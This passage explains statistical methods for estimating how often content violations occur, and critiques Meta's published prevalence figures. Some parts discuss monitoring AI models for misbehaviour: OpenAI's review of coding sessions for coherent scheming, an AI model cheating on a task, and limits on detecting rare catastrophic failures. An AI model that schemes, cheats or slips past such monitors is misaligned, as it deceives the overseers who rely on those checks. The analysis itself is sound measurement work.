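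A negative result means that the reviewer flagged fewer items than the assumed f predicts if every item were harmless. This can happen by chance or because the assumed f is too high. Some researchers round negative results up to zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when correcting a model's judgments of whether pairs of peer reviewers' comments were similar. A reader who sees only the zero may take it as evidence that there were no violations.

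This is a practical problem because validation sets are often small. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected rates for a film dataset fell below zero because the estimate of the false positive rate rested on three labels. A small validation set can also make the corrected rate very uncertain. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of whom (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but the test's false positive rate came from 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive, so the standard error of the corrected figure was 3.7 percentage points. A conventional 95% interval would run from below zero to almost 10%.

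The correction also fails if the reviewer flags nothing. If r is zero, a measured rate of zero is compatible with any prevalence. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although people who read them found 23 distinct defects. The check responded only to breakdowns and a few fixed rules, and did not use the quality scores assigned by a language model.

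### What it costs to know the false positive rate

To estimate f, the model's false positive rate, the platform has people label items and counts how many of the harmless ones the model flagged. The random error follows the same formula as for prevalence, so measuring an f of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points takes about 96,000 harmless items. With that many human labels, the platform could measure a prevalence of 0.1% directly with the same margin of error. So if f is about as high as the prevalence, the platform might as well skip the model and use the human labels alone.

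Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reached a similar conclusion for language models that grade the output of other models, known as judges. They asked when a fixed number of human labels is better used to correct a judge than to measure the quantity directly. The judge is most useful when the true rate is near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to beat direct human labelling on a benchmark where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. By their calculation, if the prevalence is 0.1%, a judge with equal false-positive and false-negative rates would need both to be below about 0.1% to beat direct labelling.

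Rechecking flagged items often takes less work than estimating f. In a sample of 100,000 views, the reviewer in the example flags about 190. If people check all of these and reject the 100 harmless ones, 90 violations remain, a prevalence of 0.09%. The remaining error is the 10 violations the reviewer missed. The platform can look for them in a random sample of the unflagged views, much as lawyers do in an elusion test.

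Pinterest usually publishes the uncorrected rate on its internal dashboards and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction only when the errors seem large enough to matter. Its rule of thumb is to correct when f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, and in the example f is more than half of that rate.

### Error rates have to come from the same traffic

A reviewer doesn't have a single false positive rate that holds for all content. Suppose that 99% of harmless views are easy to judge and the model wrongly flags 0.01% of them. The other 1% are hard, such as news reports that quote hate speech, and the model wrongly flags 9% of those. Overall, f is 0.1%, as before, but a platform could arrive at very different figures depending on which items it used to test the model:

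| Items used to estimate f | Estimated f | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of harmless views | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Easy items only | 0.01% | 0.20% |
| Reference set, half of it hard items | 4.5% | −5.0% |

Reference sets like Pinterest's resemble the last row. Tian and colleagues deliberately chose unusual items and edge cases because these best test whether a reviewer understands the policy. The comparison of models and people above shows how much such a set can differ from ordinary traffic. In area A, GPT-5.4's false positive rate was 2.7 percentage points lower than the human reviewer's, so the human must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the harmless items. If the reviewer made mistakes at the same rate on ordinary views, a platform with no violations would appear to have a prevalence of at least 2.7%.

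Test items can also be too easy. If a platform estimates r from violations that users reported or its classifiers caught, it will probably overestimate how often reviewers recognise less obvious ones.

The solution is to estimate r and f on a random part of the sample the platform is measuring. If the sample is weighted, the error rates must be weighted the same way. When the weights are views, wrongly flagging one harmless post with a million views adds as much to the measured rate as wrongly flagging a million harmless posts with one view each. Dobi and colleagues draw their human validation items from the daily sample for this reason.

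Even accurately measured error rates go out of date when the mix of content changes. Suppose a controversial election doubles the share of hard items among harmless views from 1% to 2%, while prevalence stays at 0.1%. The model's f rises from 0.1% to 0.19%, and the measured rate rises to 0.28%. If the platform corrects with last month's f, it will report a prevalence of 0.2% and wrongly conclude that violations have doubled.

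Borrowed error rates are particularly risky in comparisons, for example between two countries or two AI models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared how accurately two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points better. But the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and a Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind. The 95% interval ran from 19 to 49 points behind, so the result looked conclusive. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but left an interval more than 100 points wide. The correction divides by r − f, so when r − f is close to zero, it magnifies every error in the inputs.

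### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a method that doesn't require separate estimates of r and f. A model labels every item in a large sample, people label a random part of it, and the difference between the two sets of labels on that part corrects the model's overall rate:

estimated prevalence = model's rate on all items + average of (human label − model label) on the human-labelled part

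In the example, the model flags 0.19% of the million views. People label a random 100,000 of those views and find 100 violations, while the model flags 190 in the same sample. The average difference between the human and model labels is −90 ÷ 100,000, or −0.09 percentage points, so the estimated violation rate is 0.19% − 0.09% = 0.10%.

Nobody has to work out where the model goes wrong. If it makes most of its mistakes on news reports, a random part of the sample will contain about the same proportion of news reports as the whole sample, and the average difference will include those mistakes. A worse model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

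Of course, the human labels in the example already gave an estimate of 0.10% by themselves. The model's labels are there to reduce the luck of the draw. Suppose that the 100,000 views had happened to contain 110 violations, and the model had flagged 210 of them. The human labels alone would give 0.11%. But the model flagged only 0.19% of all the views, which suggests that this part of the sample contained too many violations. A later version of the method, called PPI++, uses that information through a tuning parameter, λ:

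estimated prevalence = human rate + λ × (model's rate on all items − model's rate on the human-labelled part)

With λ at 0.47, about the best value here, the estimate is 0.11% + 0.47 × (0.19% − 0.21%), or 0.101%. The original method is equivalent to setting λ to 1 and would overcorrect to 0.09%. With λ at 0, the platform would ignore the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, and that a good choice makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone.

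Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derived formulas for the random error of each method. From these one can calculate how many human labels it would take to measure a prevalence of 0.1% to within 0.02 points, if r is 0.9 and the platform can have as many model labels as it likes for free:

| Method | Human labels, f = 0.1% | Human labels, f = 0.01% |
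|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 96,000 | 96,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 129,000 | 23,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 105,000 | 19,000 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 55,000 | 18,000 |

When the model's false positive rate is as high as the prevalence, only PPI++ saves any human work. If the platform could lower the false positive rate to 0.01%, all three methods would need less than a quarter of the human labels. So for rare violations, reducing the model's false positives saves more human work than improving the estimation method.

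PPI++ also works better with a bad judge. In Fiedler's biology example, it at least found that Gemma was ahead, but it estimated the lead at about 15 points when the true lead was 4.8, and its interval still excluded the true value. If a judge is useless, the best λ is close to zero, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the platform's human labels.

Prediction-powered inference needs human labels from the same population as the model labels. Suppose the platform keeps using the correction of −0.09 points after prevalence has risen to 1%. If r and f are unchanged, the model flags 1.0% of views, and the estimate is 0.91%. A Rogan–Gladen correction with the old error rates would still give 1%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it stays accurate when prevalence changes, as long as r and f stay the same. When the mix of easy and hard items changes, as in the election example,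 r and f change too, and old labels are unsafe with either method. A platform that already sends a random part of each day's sample to people can avoid the problem by using those fresh labels.

Other recent work aims to use fewer human labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) assumes that the judge's error rates lie within certain limits, which makes estimates more precise when human labels are scarce but introduces a small bias. One version allows error rates to differ between groups of items. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) lets researchers check the interval as labels come in and stop when it is narrow enough. In one of its tests, all the judges failed together on about 8% of items, but the intervals remained valid because they depend on random human audits rather than the judges' accuracy.

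### The assumption that the human label is right

All of these methods correct a model's labels towards human ones. Lee and colleagues explicitly treat human evaluation as the truth, and Chen and colleagues define the quantity they estimate as the average human label. Random audits protect against any error the model makes, but not against the auditors' own mistakes.

If true prevalence is 0.1% and the reviewers who provide the final labels recognise only 80% of violations but never flag a harmless item, prediction-powered inference will converge on an estimate of 0.08%. More labels will narrow the interval around 0.08% until it excludes the true 0.1%. When a model correctly flags a violation that the reviewers missed, that flag will be counted as a false positive.

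Even expert labels may need revising. Pinterest's specialists rechecked the labels for policy area A before the comparison with the models, presumably because they expected to change some. Human labels can also depend on the model they are supposed to check. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the form showed people the judge's verdict, which may have drawn their answers towards it. Hiding the model's label until the person has decided would avoid this.

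*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for human error too. Its method recovers a judge's true error rates from imperfect human labels if the human error rates are known, and if the person and the judge make their mistakes independently on items of the same kind. Both conditions are hard to meet. Measuring the human error rates requires more accurate labels, which don't exist for violations that even experts can't recognise. The mistakes may not be independent either, because an ambiguous post that fools a person may well fool a model. If both miss the same violation, their labels agree, and the comparison counts it as a harmless item that both judged correctly.

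## What can be concluded when few or no violations are found

Meta publishes prevalence as a range for most of its rules. When violations are so rare that its samples contain too few to estimate a range, it publishes only an upper limit. In Meta's example, an upper limit of 0.04% for terrorist propaganda means, with 95% confidence, that no more than 4 in every 10,000 views were of content that broke the rule. The true figure could be just below 0.04% or a hundredth of that.

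### The rule of three

Suppose a platform draws n views at random, a perfect reviewer checks them all, and none is a violation. If prevalence is p, each view has a chance of 1 − p of being harmless, so the chance that all n are harmless is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The higher the prevalence, the less likely such a clean sample becomes. The 95% upper limit is the prevalence at which its chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

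upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, if a random sample of n views contains no violations, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate is about 3/n. That limit is 0.04%, Meta's figure, for 7,500 views and 0.01% for 30,000.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Some surgeons were claiming that their keyhole operations had caused no deaths, or even no complications. The paper advised using the rule when there are more than 30 patients. A surgeon with no complications in 100 operations can rule out a complication rate above 3%, but can't rule out a rate of 2%, because about one in eight surgeons with that rate would also have no complications in 100 operations.

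Researchers can also use the rule to work out how rare an event a planned sample is likely to catch. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had AI models write new replies in about 100,000 public conversations. They calculated that a failure with a true rate of 0.003% had a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

A sample with no violations cannot show that the violation rate is zero. NAPPO, a plant health organisation, says in its guidance on inspecting shipments that sampling "can never prove that a pest is truly absent". Inspectors can only choose a confidence level, commonly 99% for plants that people will grow and between 80% and 95% for fruit, vegetables and cut flowers. At 99% confidence the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6, and at 80% it becomes 1.6.

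### Exact limits for small counts

If the sample contains only a few violations, the usual margin of 1.96 standard errors is unreliable. With no violations, the estimated standard error is zero, so the margin would be zero too, as if the prevalence were known exactly. *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (Bayer, Fay and Graubard, 2022) cites simulations in which nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true prevalence less than 85% of the time when it was below 2%.

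The Clopper–Pearson method avoids the problem by using exact binomial probabilities. If the sample contains k violations, the upper limit is the prevalence at which a sample would have only a 5% chance of containing k or fewer. In a spreadsheet, it is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. An analyst who also wants a lower limit usually allows 2.5% for error at each end, which raises the upper end slightly. For a sample of 10,000 views, the results in violations per 10,000 are:

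| Violations found | 95% upper limit | Two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 0.2 to 7.2 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 4.8 to 18.4 |

For other large samples, dividing the figures in the table by n gives nearly the same answer as the exact method. If Meta's hypothetical 0.04% came from a sample of 7,500 views with no violations, a single violation would have raised the limit to 0.063%. This is why Meta warns that its limits may move by a few hundredths of a percentage point between reports without any real change. A reader who sees only the 0.04% limit can't tell whether it came from that sample or from one with 5 violations in about 26,000 views.

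Whether to use a one-sided limit or a two-sided interval depends on the question. *READY or Not* (2026), which evaluates AI agents for business use, calculates a one-sided limit because only how low an agent's success rate might be matters there. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses two-sided intervals to check whether decision rules keep their error rates under a promised 5%. It counts a promise as kept if the whole interval is at or below 5%, as broken if the whole interval is above 5%, and otherwise as undetermined. A platform could do the same with a target prevalence of 0.05%. With 10,000 labels, it could say it had met the target only if it found no violations, and that it had missed the target only if it found 11 or more. With 1 to 10 violations, the result would be undetermined.

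Upper limits work poorly as inputs to further calculations. If ten equally large countries each have a clean sample of 3,000 views, each has an upper limit of 0.1%, and the average of those limits is also 0.1%. But the ten samples together make a clean sample of 30,000 views, which supports a limit of 0.01% for the whole platform. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits compounds their pessimism, and that comparing them can also mislead. An eleventh country with 10 violations in 30,000 views would have a limit of 0.057%, so ranking by upper limits would make it look safer than the ten countries where reviewers found nothing. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that decision-makers should use the full range of plausible rates, taking into account what they knew beforehand, rather than a deliberately cautious bound.

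The rule of three also needs adjusting if some views were more likely than others to enter the sample. In the stratified design that Barnett tested for YouTube, 2,098 of the 4,000 labels went to the lowest-risk stratum, which held 80% of views. If all 4,000 views were harmless, that stratum could still have a violation rate of 3 ÷ 2,098, or 0.143%, which is 0.114% of all views. A simple random sample of 4,000 views with no violations would give a smaller upper limit of 0.075%. Oversampling risky content therefore raises the upper limit when reviewers find no violations, because the limit depends on the content that the platform sampled most thinly.

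### Reviewers who miss violations

So far the reviewer has been perfect. If the reviewer recognises only a share r of violations, a sampled view produces a correct flag with probability r × p rather than p. The rule of three then limits r × p, and dividing by r gives

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ (r × n)

If a reviewer checks 30,000 views and flags none, the upper limit on the violation rate is 1 in 10,000 if the reviewer catches every violation, but 1 in 2,000 if the reviewer catches only 20% of them (r = 0.2). False positives don't weaken this limit, because a reviewer who flagged nothing made none.

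Overestimating r makes the upper limit on the violation rate too low, and r is usually estimated from a small test. A reviewer who recognised all 20 violations in a test set could still have a sensitivity of only 0.86. Bayer and colleagues' method combines the uncertainty from the sample with that in the reviewer's error rates. It is simpler and more cautious to calculate both the lower limit on r and the upper limit on the violation rate at 97.5% confidence, which gives r = 0.832 and replaces the 3 with 3.69. For the 30,000 views, the upper limit is then 3.69 ÷ (0.832 × 30,000), or about 1 in 6,800.

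An average r can also hide a kind of violation that the reviewer never recognises. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) combine automatic labels with accurate checks. Their guarantee requires every true failure to have some minimum chance of receiving an accurate check. Without that condition, they point out, the automatic labeller could systematically miss failures, and the data would not support any limit.

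In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI registered a prediction in advance that no new kind of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 would occur in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic. They explicitly assumed that their audit would certainly notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000. A new kind with a rate of 0.00286% would appear 20 times on average in that sample, and almost always at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds, so each could have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit found no new kind. If the audit needed ten recognised cases but recognised only a fifth of all cases, the threshold would rise from 0.00286% to 0.014%.

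### Ruling out a small number of violations

A low violation rate can still mean many violations. If an AI developer has 100 million transcripts and finds no violations in a random 30,000 of them, the limit of 1 in 10,000 still allows up to 10,000 violations in the full set, so the sample can't show that there were no more than 10.

It reviews a randomly chosen fraction q of all transcripts. Any particular violation has a chance q of being in that fraction and a chance r of being recognised if it is, so the review misses it with probability 1 − q × r. If there were 11 violations, and the reviewer's mistakes were independent, the review would miss them all with probability

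(1 − q × r)¹¹

If a developer reviews a random fraction q of its 100 million transcripts, and a reviewer recognizes each violation with probability r, the chance of missing all of 11 violations is (1 − qr)^11. Finding no violations rules out 11 or more at 95% confidence only if this chance is 0.05 or less, which requires qr to be at least 0.238. Even with a perfect reviewer, the developer has to review about 24 million transcripts, or 24% of the total. With r = 0.2, reviewing all 100 million would still leave an 8.6% chance of missing all 11 violations, and the smallest number the developer could rule out would be 14.

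The table shows the share of transcripts that the developer must review, without finding a violation, to exclude a given number.

| To exclude | r = 1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 0.30% | 0.60% | 1.5% |
| 100 or more | 3.0% | 5.9% | 15% |
| 11 or more | 24% | 48% | impossible |
| 5 or more | 45% | 90% | impossible |
| 1 or more | 95% | impossible | impossible |

These shares barely depend on the number of transcripts, as long as it is large. To rule out even a single violation, the developer needs a reviewer with a sensitivity of at least 0.95, and if the sensitivity is exactly 0.95, every transcript must be reviewed.

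Nuclear inspectors also work with an absolute amount. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the International Atomic Energy Agency sets its sample sizes by the probability of finding at least one defective item if enough items are defective to yield a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly what a bomb requires. If a store held 200 containers and someone had to tamper with 11 to divert that much, an inspector who never missed a defect would need to check 47 of them for a 95% chance of finding one that had been tampered with. The developer needs to check about the same fraction of its transcripts, but that means reading 24 million of them, which is far harder than checking 47 containers.

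### Violations that come in clusters

The rule of three assumes that each unit in the sample is an independent draw. But violations often come in groups, since a spammer posts the same link many times and an AI model that starts cheating on a task may continue for the rest of the session. *Risk Based Sampling*, NAPPO's plant inspection manual, has a separate calculation for pests that cluster.

Suppose a developer draws 150 sessions at random and a perfect reviewer checks all 200 actions in each. The reviewer has then checked 30,000 actions, but they come from only 150 independent draws. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is

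effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of units in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between units in the same cluster. If ρ is 0, actions in the same session are no more alike than actions from different sessions. If ρ is 1, either every action in a session is a violation or none is.

| ρ | Effective sample size | Upper limit if no violations are found |
|---|---|---|
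| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | about 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 0.1 | about 1,400 | 1 in 480 |
| 1 | 150 | 1 in 50 |

A within-session correlation (ρ) of 0.01 reduces the effective sample size by two thirds. A sample without violations contains no information about how violations cluster, so the developer has to take ρ from earlier data or assume the worst case and count each session as a single observation.

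It could avoid the problem by drawing 30,000 actions individually from all its sessions. The limit of 1 in 10,000 would then hold for actions, however much the violations cluster. It would not apply to the share of sessions with a violation, which could be much higher if most of those sessions contained only one violation.

Clustering can also make the reviewer's mistakes occur together. If the 11 violations in the earlier example are copies of the same trick, a reviewer who falls for one may fall for all of them. If so, a full review at r = 0.2 would have an 80% chance of missing everything, rather than 8.6%.

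### A limit applies only to the period sampled

A sample can put an upper limit on prevalence only for the period it was drawn from. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, which the company attributed to real-world events. Even if both estimates are accurate, using the earlier one as a forecast would have underestimated prevalence two quarters later.

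AI models' misbehaviour rates also change, even without a new release. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates across four versions of ChatGPT's reasoning models. For the median category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed from one model to the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of the variation.

Li and colleagues note that past draws contain no information about the next one if the rate can change arbitrarily between draws. A developer who wants to apply an old limit to a new quarter therefore needs a reason from outside the old sample to believe that the rate has not risen.

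Each 95% limit may have a 5% chance of being too low, so if a platform publishes one every month, the chance that at least one is too low can reach 46% over a year. A similar problem arises when a developer keeps testing until its limit looks good enough, because each test is another opportunity to get a good result by chance.

Li and colleagues designed an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure testers have not yet seen. The limit stays valid however often the developer checks it. If the system and its tasks stay the same, the chance can only fall as testers see more kinds of failure, so earlier sessions remain informative. The researchers tried the method on real coding sessions whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. Treating the labels as perfect, they needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind was below 10%.

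### When a rate is the right target

A rate is a sensible target when violations are frequent and each does modest harm. The total harm is then roughly proportional to the number of violations, so a platform that halves the prevalence of nudity also halves, roughly, the harm it causes. If the estimated rate is off by a tenth, the estimated harm is off by about a tenth too, and the platform can adjust next quarter.

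A rate is the wrong thing to estimate if a single violation could be catastrophic. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one. But a billion conversations with the deployed model would include about a hundred.

Even a very large record with no detected violations is compatible with some severe ones. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of its internal coding sessions over five months, and that no real session had triggered the highest severity level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. If there were 30 million independent sessions, the upper limit on the rate of such behaviour is 1 in 10 million for a perfect monitor and 1 in 2 million for one that detects 20% of cases (r =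 0.2). If the true rate were at these limits and stayed there, we would expect 10 or 50 cases, respectively, in the next 100 million sessions.

For harm of this kind, the developer's ability to stop the action matters more than how precisely it can count violations afterwards. OpenAI's monitor reviewed sessions after the model had acted, though SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that a faster version could eventually check actions beforehand.

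## Checking whether a published prevalence figure measures the harm

In July 2026, Benjamin Good, Meta's global director of core policy, testified to an Australian royal commission (a public inquiry) on antisemitism. He estimated that roughly 0.02% of content was hateful conduct, according to Michael West Media's *How online hate speech slips through the cracks at Meta* (2026). He also accepted that Meta was acting on about 79% less hateful conduct than before January 2025. Facebook's hate speech removals had fallen from about 5.8 million items in the last quarter of 2024 to 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Information Age's *Meta TikTok grilled at antisemitism royal commission*.

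To judge whether to believe the 0.02% figure, a reader needs to know what Meta left out of the sample and which rule its reviewers applied, as well as the sample size.

### What the sample leaves out

Meta's samples leave out private messages and up to a tenth of other views. Meta also says it does not sample every part of its platforms for every type of violation. Suppose prevalence outside private messages is 0.02% in the 90% of views the samples cover and 1% in the other 10%. Prevalence across all these views is then 0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 0.12%, six times the published figure. There is no evidence that prevalence is that high in the uncovered views, but the samples can't rule it out.

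Leaving out private messages matters most for harms that often happen in them. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta sent more than 660,000 reports of inappropriate interactions with children to the US clearing house for child exploitation reports. This category includes cases where an adult directly asks a child for sexual images. The prevalence figures don't include any such requests made in private chats.

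For some harms, Meta publishes no prevalence figure. When a committee of British MPs asked how common misinformation was on its platforms, Meta (2026) answered that it could not produce a figure as it does for bullying. It instead gave enforcement counts, such as the 1.1 billion fake accounts it acted on in one quarter on Facebook, 99.9% of which it found before a user reported them. The MPs could not work out from these counts how much misinformation people saw.

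An overall prevalence figure can also hide a change in one type of violation. According to Australian Jewish News' *Platforms can't measure antisemitism*, Meta does not track hateful conduct by the group it targets, so it could not tell the commission whether antisemitism was rising. If views of antisemitic posts made up a tenth of all hateful views and then tripled while the rest stayed the same, prevalence would rise from 0.020% to 0.024%, and both figures round to 0.02%.

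### Whether the rule changed

In January 2025, Meta began to rely on user reports to enforce its rules against less severe violations, and it rewrote its hate speech policy.

Documents that Meta gave the royal commission show that its rules allow claims such as "immigrants are criminals" and "gay people are sinners" (Maguire, 2026, *Meta documents on allowed 'offensive' speech scrutinized at Australian inquiry*). Meta says it distinguishes offensive speech from content it believes is likely to cause harm offline. That distinction is defensible, but a prevalence figure based on it doesn't count the speech Meta permits.

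SMEX argued that the looser rule would reduce counted violations even if harmful content did not fall. A looser rule can also hide an increase in harmful content. Suppose that 2 in every 10,000 views break the old rule. The new rule permits a quarter of this material, while the share of views going to all of it grows by a third. Prevalence under the new rule is then 2 × 4/3 × 3/4, which is still 2 in 10,000.

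A platform can separate the effect of a new rule from a real change in content by having reviewers label the same sample under both the old and new rules. Meta's summaries of its 2025 reports contain no such comparison, so readers can't safely treat the hate speech figures from before and after January 2025 as one continuous series.

### Whether the labelling changed

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) were the first to cover the new approach. Meta took action on less content in a range of policy areas, while prevalence was "largely unchanged for most problem areas". The company's case for the changes was that it had been making too many mistakes: it estimated that one or two in ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been wrong. By the third quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), more than 90% of removals on Facebook were correct.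 (This is what Meta calls "enforcement precision", so the term has its ordinary meaning. The figure of less than 0.1% quoted earlier is a separate one, for mistaken removals as a share of all content.)

Violent and graphic content on Facebook was one of the exceptions. Its measured prevalence roughly tripled in 18 months, and Meta explained the changes differently from one report to the next.

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation of the change |
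|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistaken removals |
| Q2 2025 | higher again | Changes made to reduce mistaken removals |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and review procedures |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

If Meta is right about the third quarter, much of that rise came from changes in how reviewers labelled content rather than from more violations on the platform. But that would mean reviewers had been missing violations before, so the earlier figures were too low.

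Instagram's figures for nudity had the same problem. In its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta attributed an apparent increase to better measurement and said that views of such content had not actually risen. It attributed further increases in each of the next two quarters to reviewer training. In the second of those quarters, the figure rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. If the true rate didn't change that quarter and the new labels are right, the old procedure was finding only about two thirds of the violations.

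Meta announced in March 2026 that AI tools would help measure prevalence in its next reports. Those reports put the prevalence of nudity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.10–0.11% two quarters earlier. Meta credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement, which may well be right, but a change in how the samples were labelled could also lower the figure. Relabelling part of the older sample with the new tools would show how much of the fall is real.

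### How removals can fall by 79% while prevalence stays flat

The Online Hate Prevention Institute argues in *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* that this combination "should not be possible". It says that either Meta used to remove enormous amounts of hate speech that nobody would have seen, or Meta's metric doesn't measure what people see.

The institute's own numbers suggest a third possibility. It calculates that Australian Facebook users view hateful material about 577,000 times a year per 100,000 users, or 5.8 times each. At a prevalence of 0.02%, that implies about 29,000 views of all content per user per year. If 3 billion users worldwide viewed that much, Facebook would serve about 22 trillion views a quarter, including 4.3 billion of hateful material.

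Facebook removed 4.6 million fewer items in the later quarter. If each of those items stayed up and drew 50 views, people would see hate speech 230 million more times, but prevalence would rise by only 0.001 percentage points, which rounding would hide. The published figure would rise from 0.02% to 0.03% only if each item drew about 470 views. Some of the drop in removals presumably came from posts that the new rules allow, or from mistaken removals that Meta stopped making.

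So a flat prevalence figure does not show that Meta is hiding anything. The change may still have caused harm, because a metric reported to two decimals is too coarse to register a few hundred million extra views.

### How the views are spread over people

Five or six views of hate speech a year sounds mild, and it would be if everyone saw the same number. If 1% of users received all of them, those users would see about 577 each, or 11 a week. Prevalence would be identical in both cases. (The institute's worldwide total of 5.8 billion views a year appears to be a slip. At 5.8 views each, 3 billion users would see about 17 billion.)

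People targeted for abuse are one group with heavy exposure to it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, collected nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the US Congress in the six months before and after the policy change. Abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000, and violent threats from 1,800 to 7,600 (ASIS International, 2026). Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025 (The Star's *Watchdog*, 2026).

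The reply and the count can both be true, because an extra 54,000 comments could make a politician's page much more threatening without noticeably changing an average over trillions of views.

Language models labelled the comments in this count, and Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* puts their accuracy at about 79% on manual validation. If that applied to all 8 million comments, about 1.7 million labels would be wrong, far more than the 102,000 comments the models flagged as abusive. The 79% therefore probably refers to a smaller set with a much higher share of abuse. If the models' error rates were the same in both periods, labelling errors alone would not make an unchanged rate of abuse look like a threefold rise. But comparing two periods can't separate the effect of Meta's new policy from the effects of a change of president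 and a year of political violence.

A platform can answer the question about averages by publishing user reach (the share of users who saw at least one violation) and the number of violations that the most exposed 1% of users saw.

### What outside reviewers checked

Platforms often cite independent reviews of their metrics. Readers can better judge these reviews if they know who paid for them and what the reviewers could examine.

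Google paid for Barnett's review of YouTube's metric. The review did not cover the data, the code or the quality of the human labels. Barnett still concluded that labelling errors were unlikely to be common, because reviewers can consult senior colleagues and language experts, the company audits their decisions, and it waits 14 days after each quarter so that they can correct mistakes. These precautions are sensible, but they don't show how often reviewers make mistakes. With a measured prevalence of 0.18%, a false positive rate of 0.05% would account for more than a quarter of that figure.

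In 2019, Facebook's Data Transparency Advisory Group, the outside experts who compared prevalence to a crime survey, found the company's approach broadly reasonable but urged it to publish more about how accurate its reviewers and software were. In 2022, Meta released an assessment it had commissioned from the accountancy firm EY, which concluded that the metrics for the last quarter of 2021 were fairly stated and that the company's internal controls worked.

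An assessment like EY's is good evidence that a company calculated its figure as it says it did, but it is no evidence that the company's definition of a violation covers what hurts people.

### Asking users

Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who later worked as a consultant for Instagram, described another way to measure harm to a US Senate subcommittee in November 2023. Instagram had asked users in a survey what had happened to them on the app in the previous seven days. Among those aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances. The Wall Street Journal reported that users were 100 times more likely to say they had witnessed bullying than Meta's prevalence figures suggested.

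Andy Stone, the Meta spokesman, replied that surveys and prevalence measure different things and that the company acts on both. He was right about the difference, and it can be large. If a share p of views are violations and a person sees v views a week, the chance of seeing at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)ᵛ

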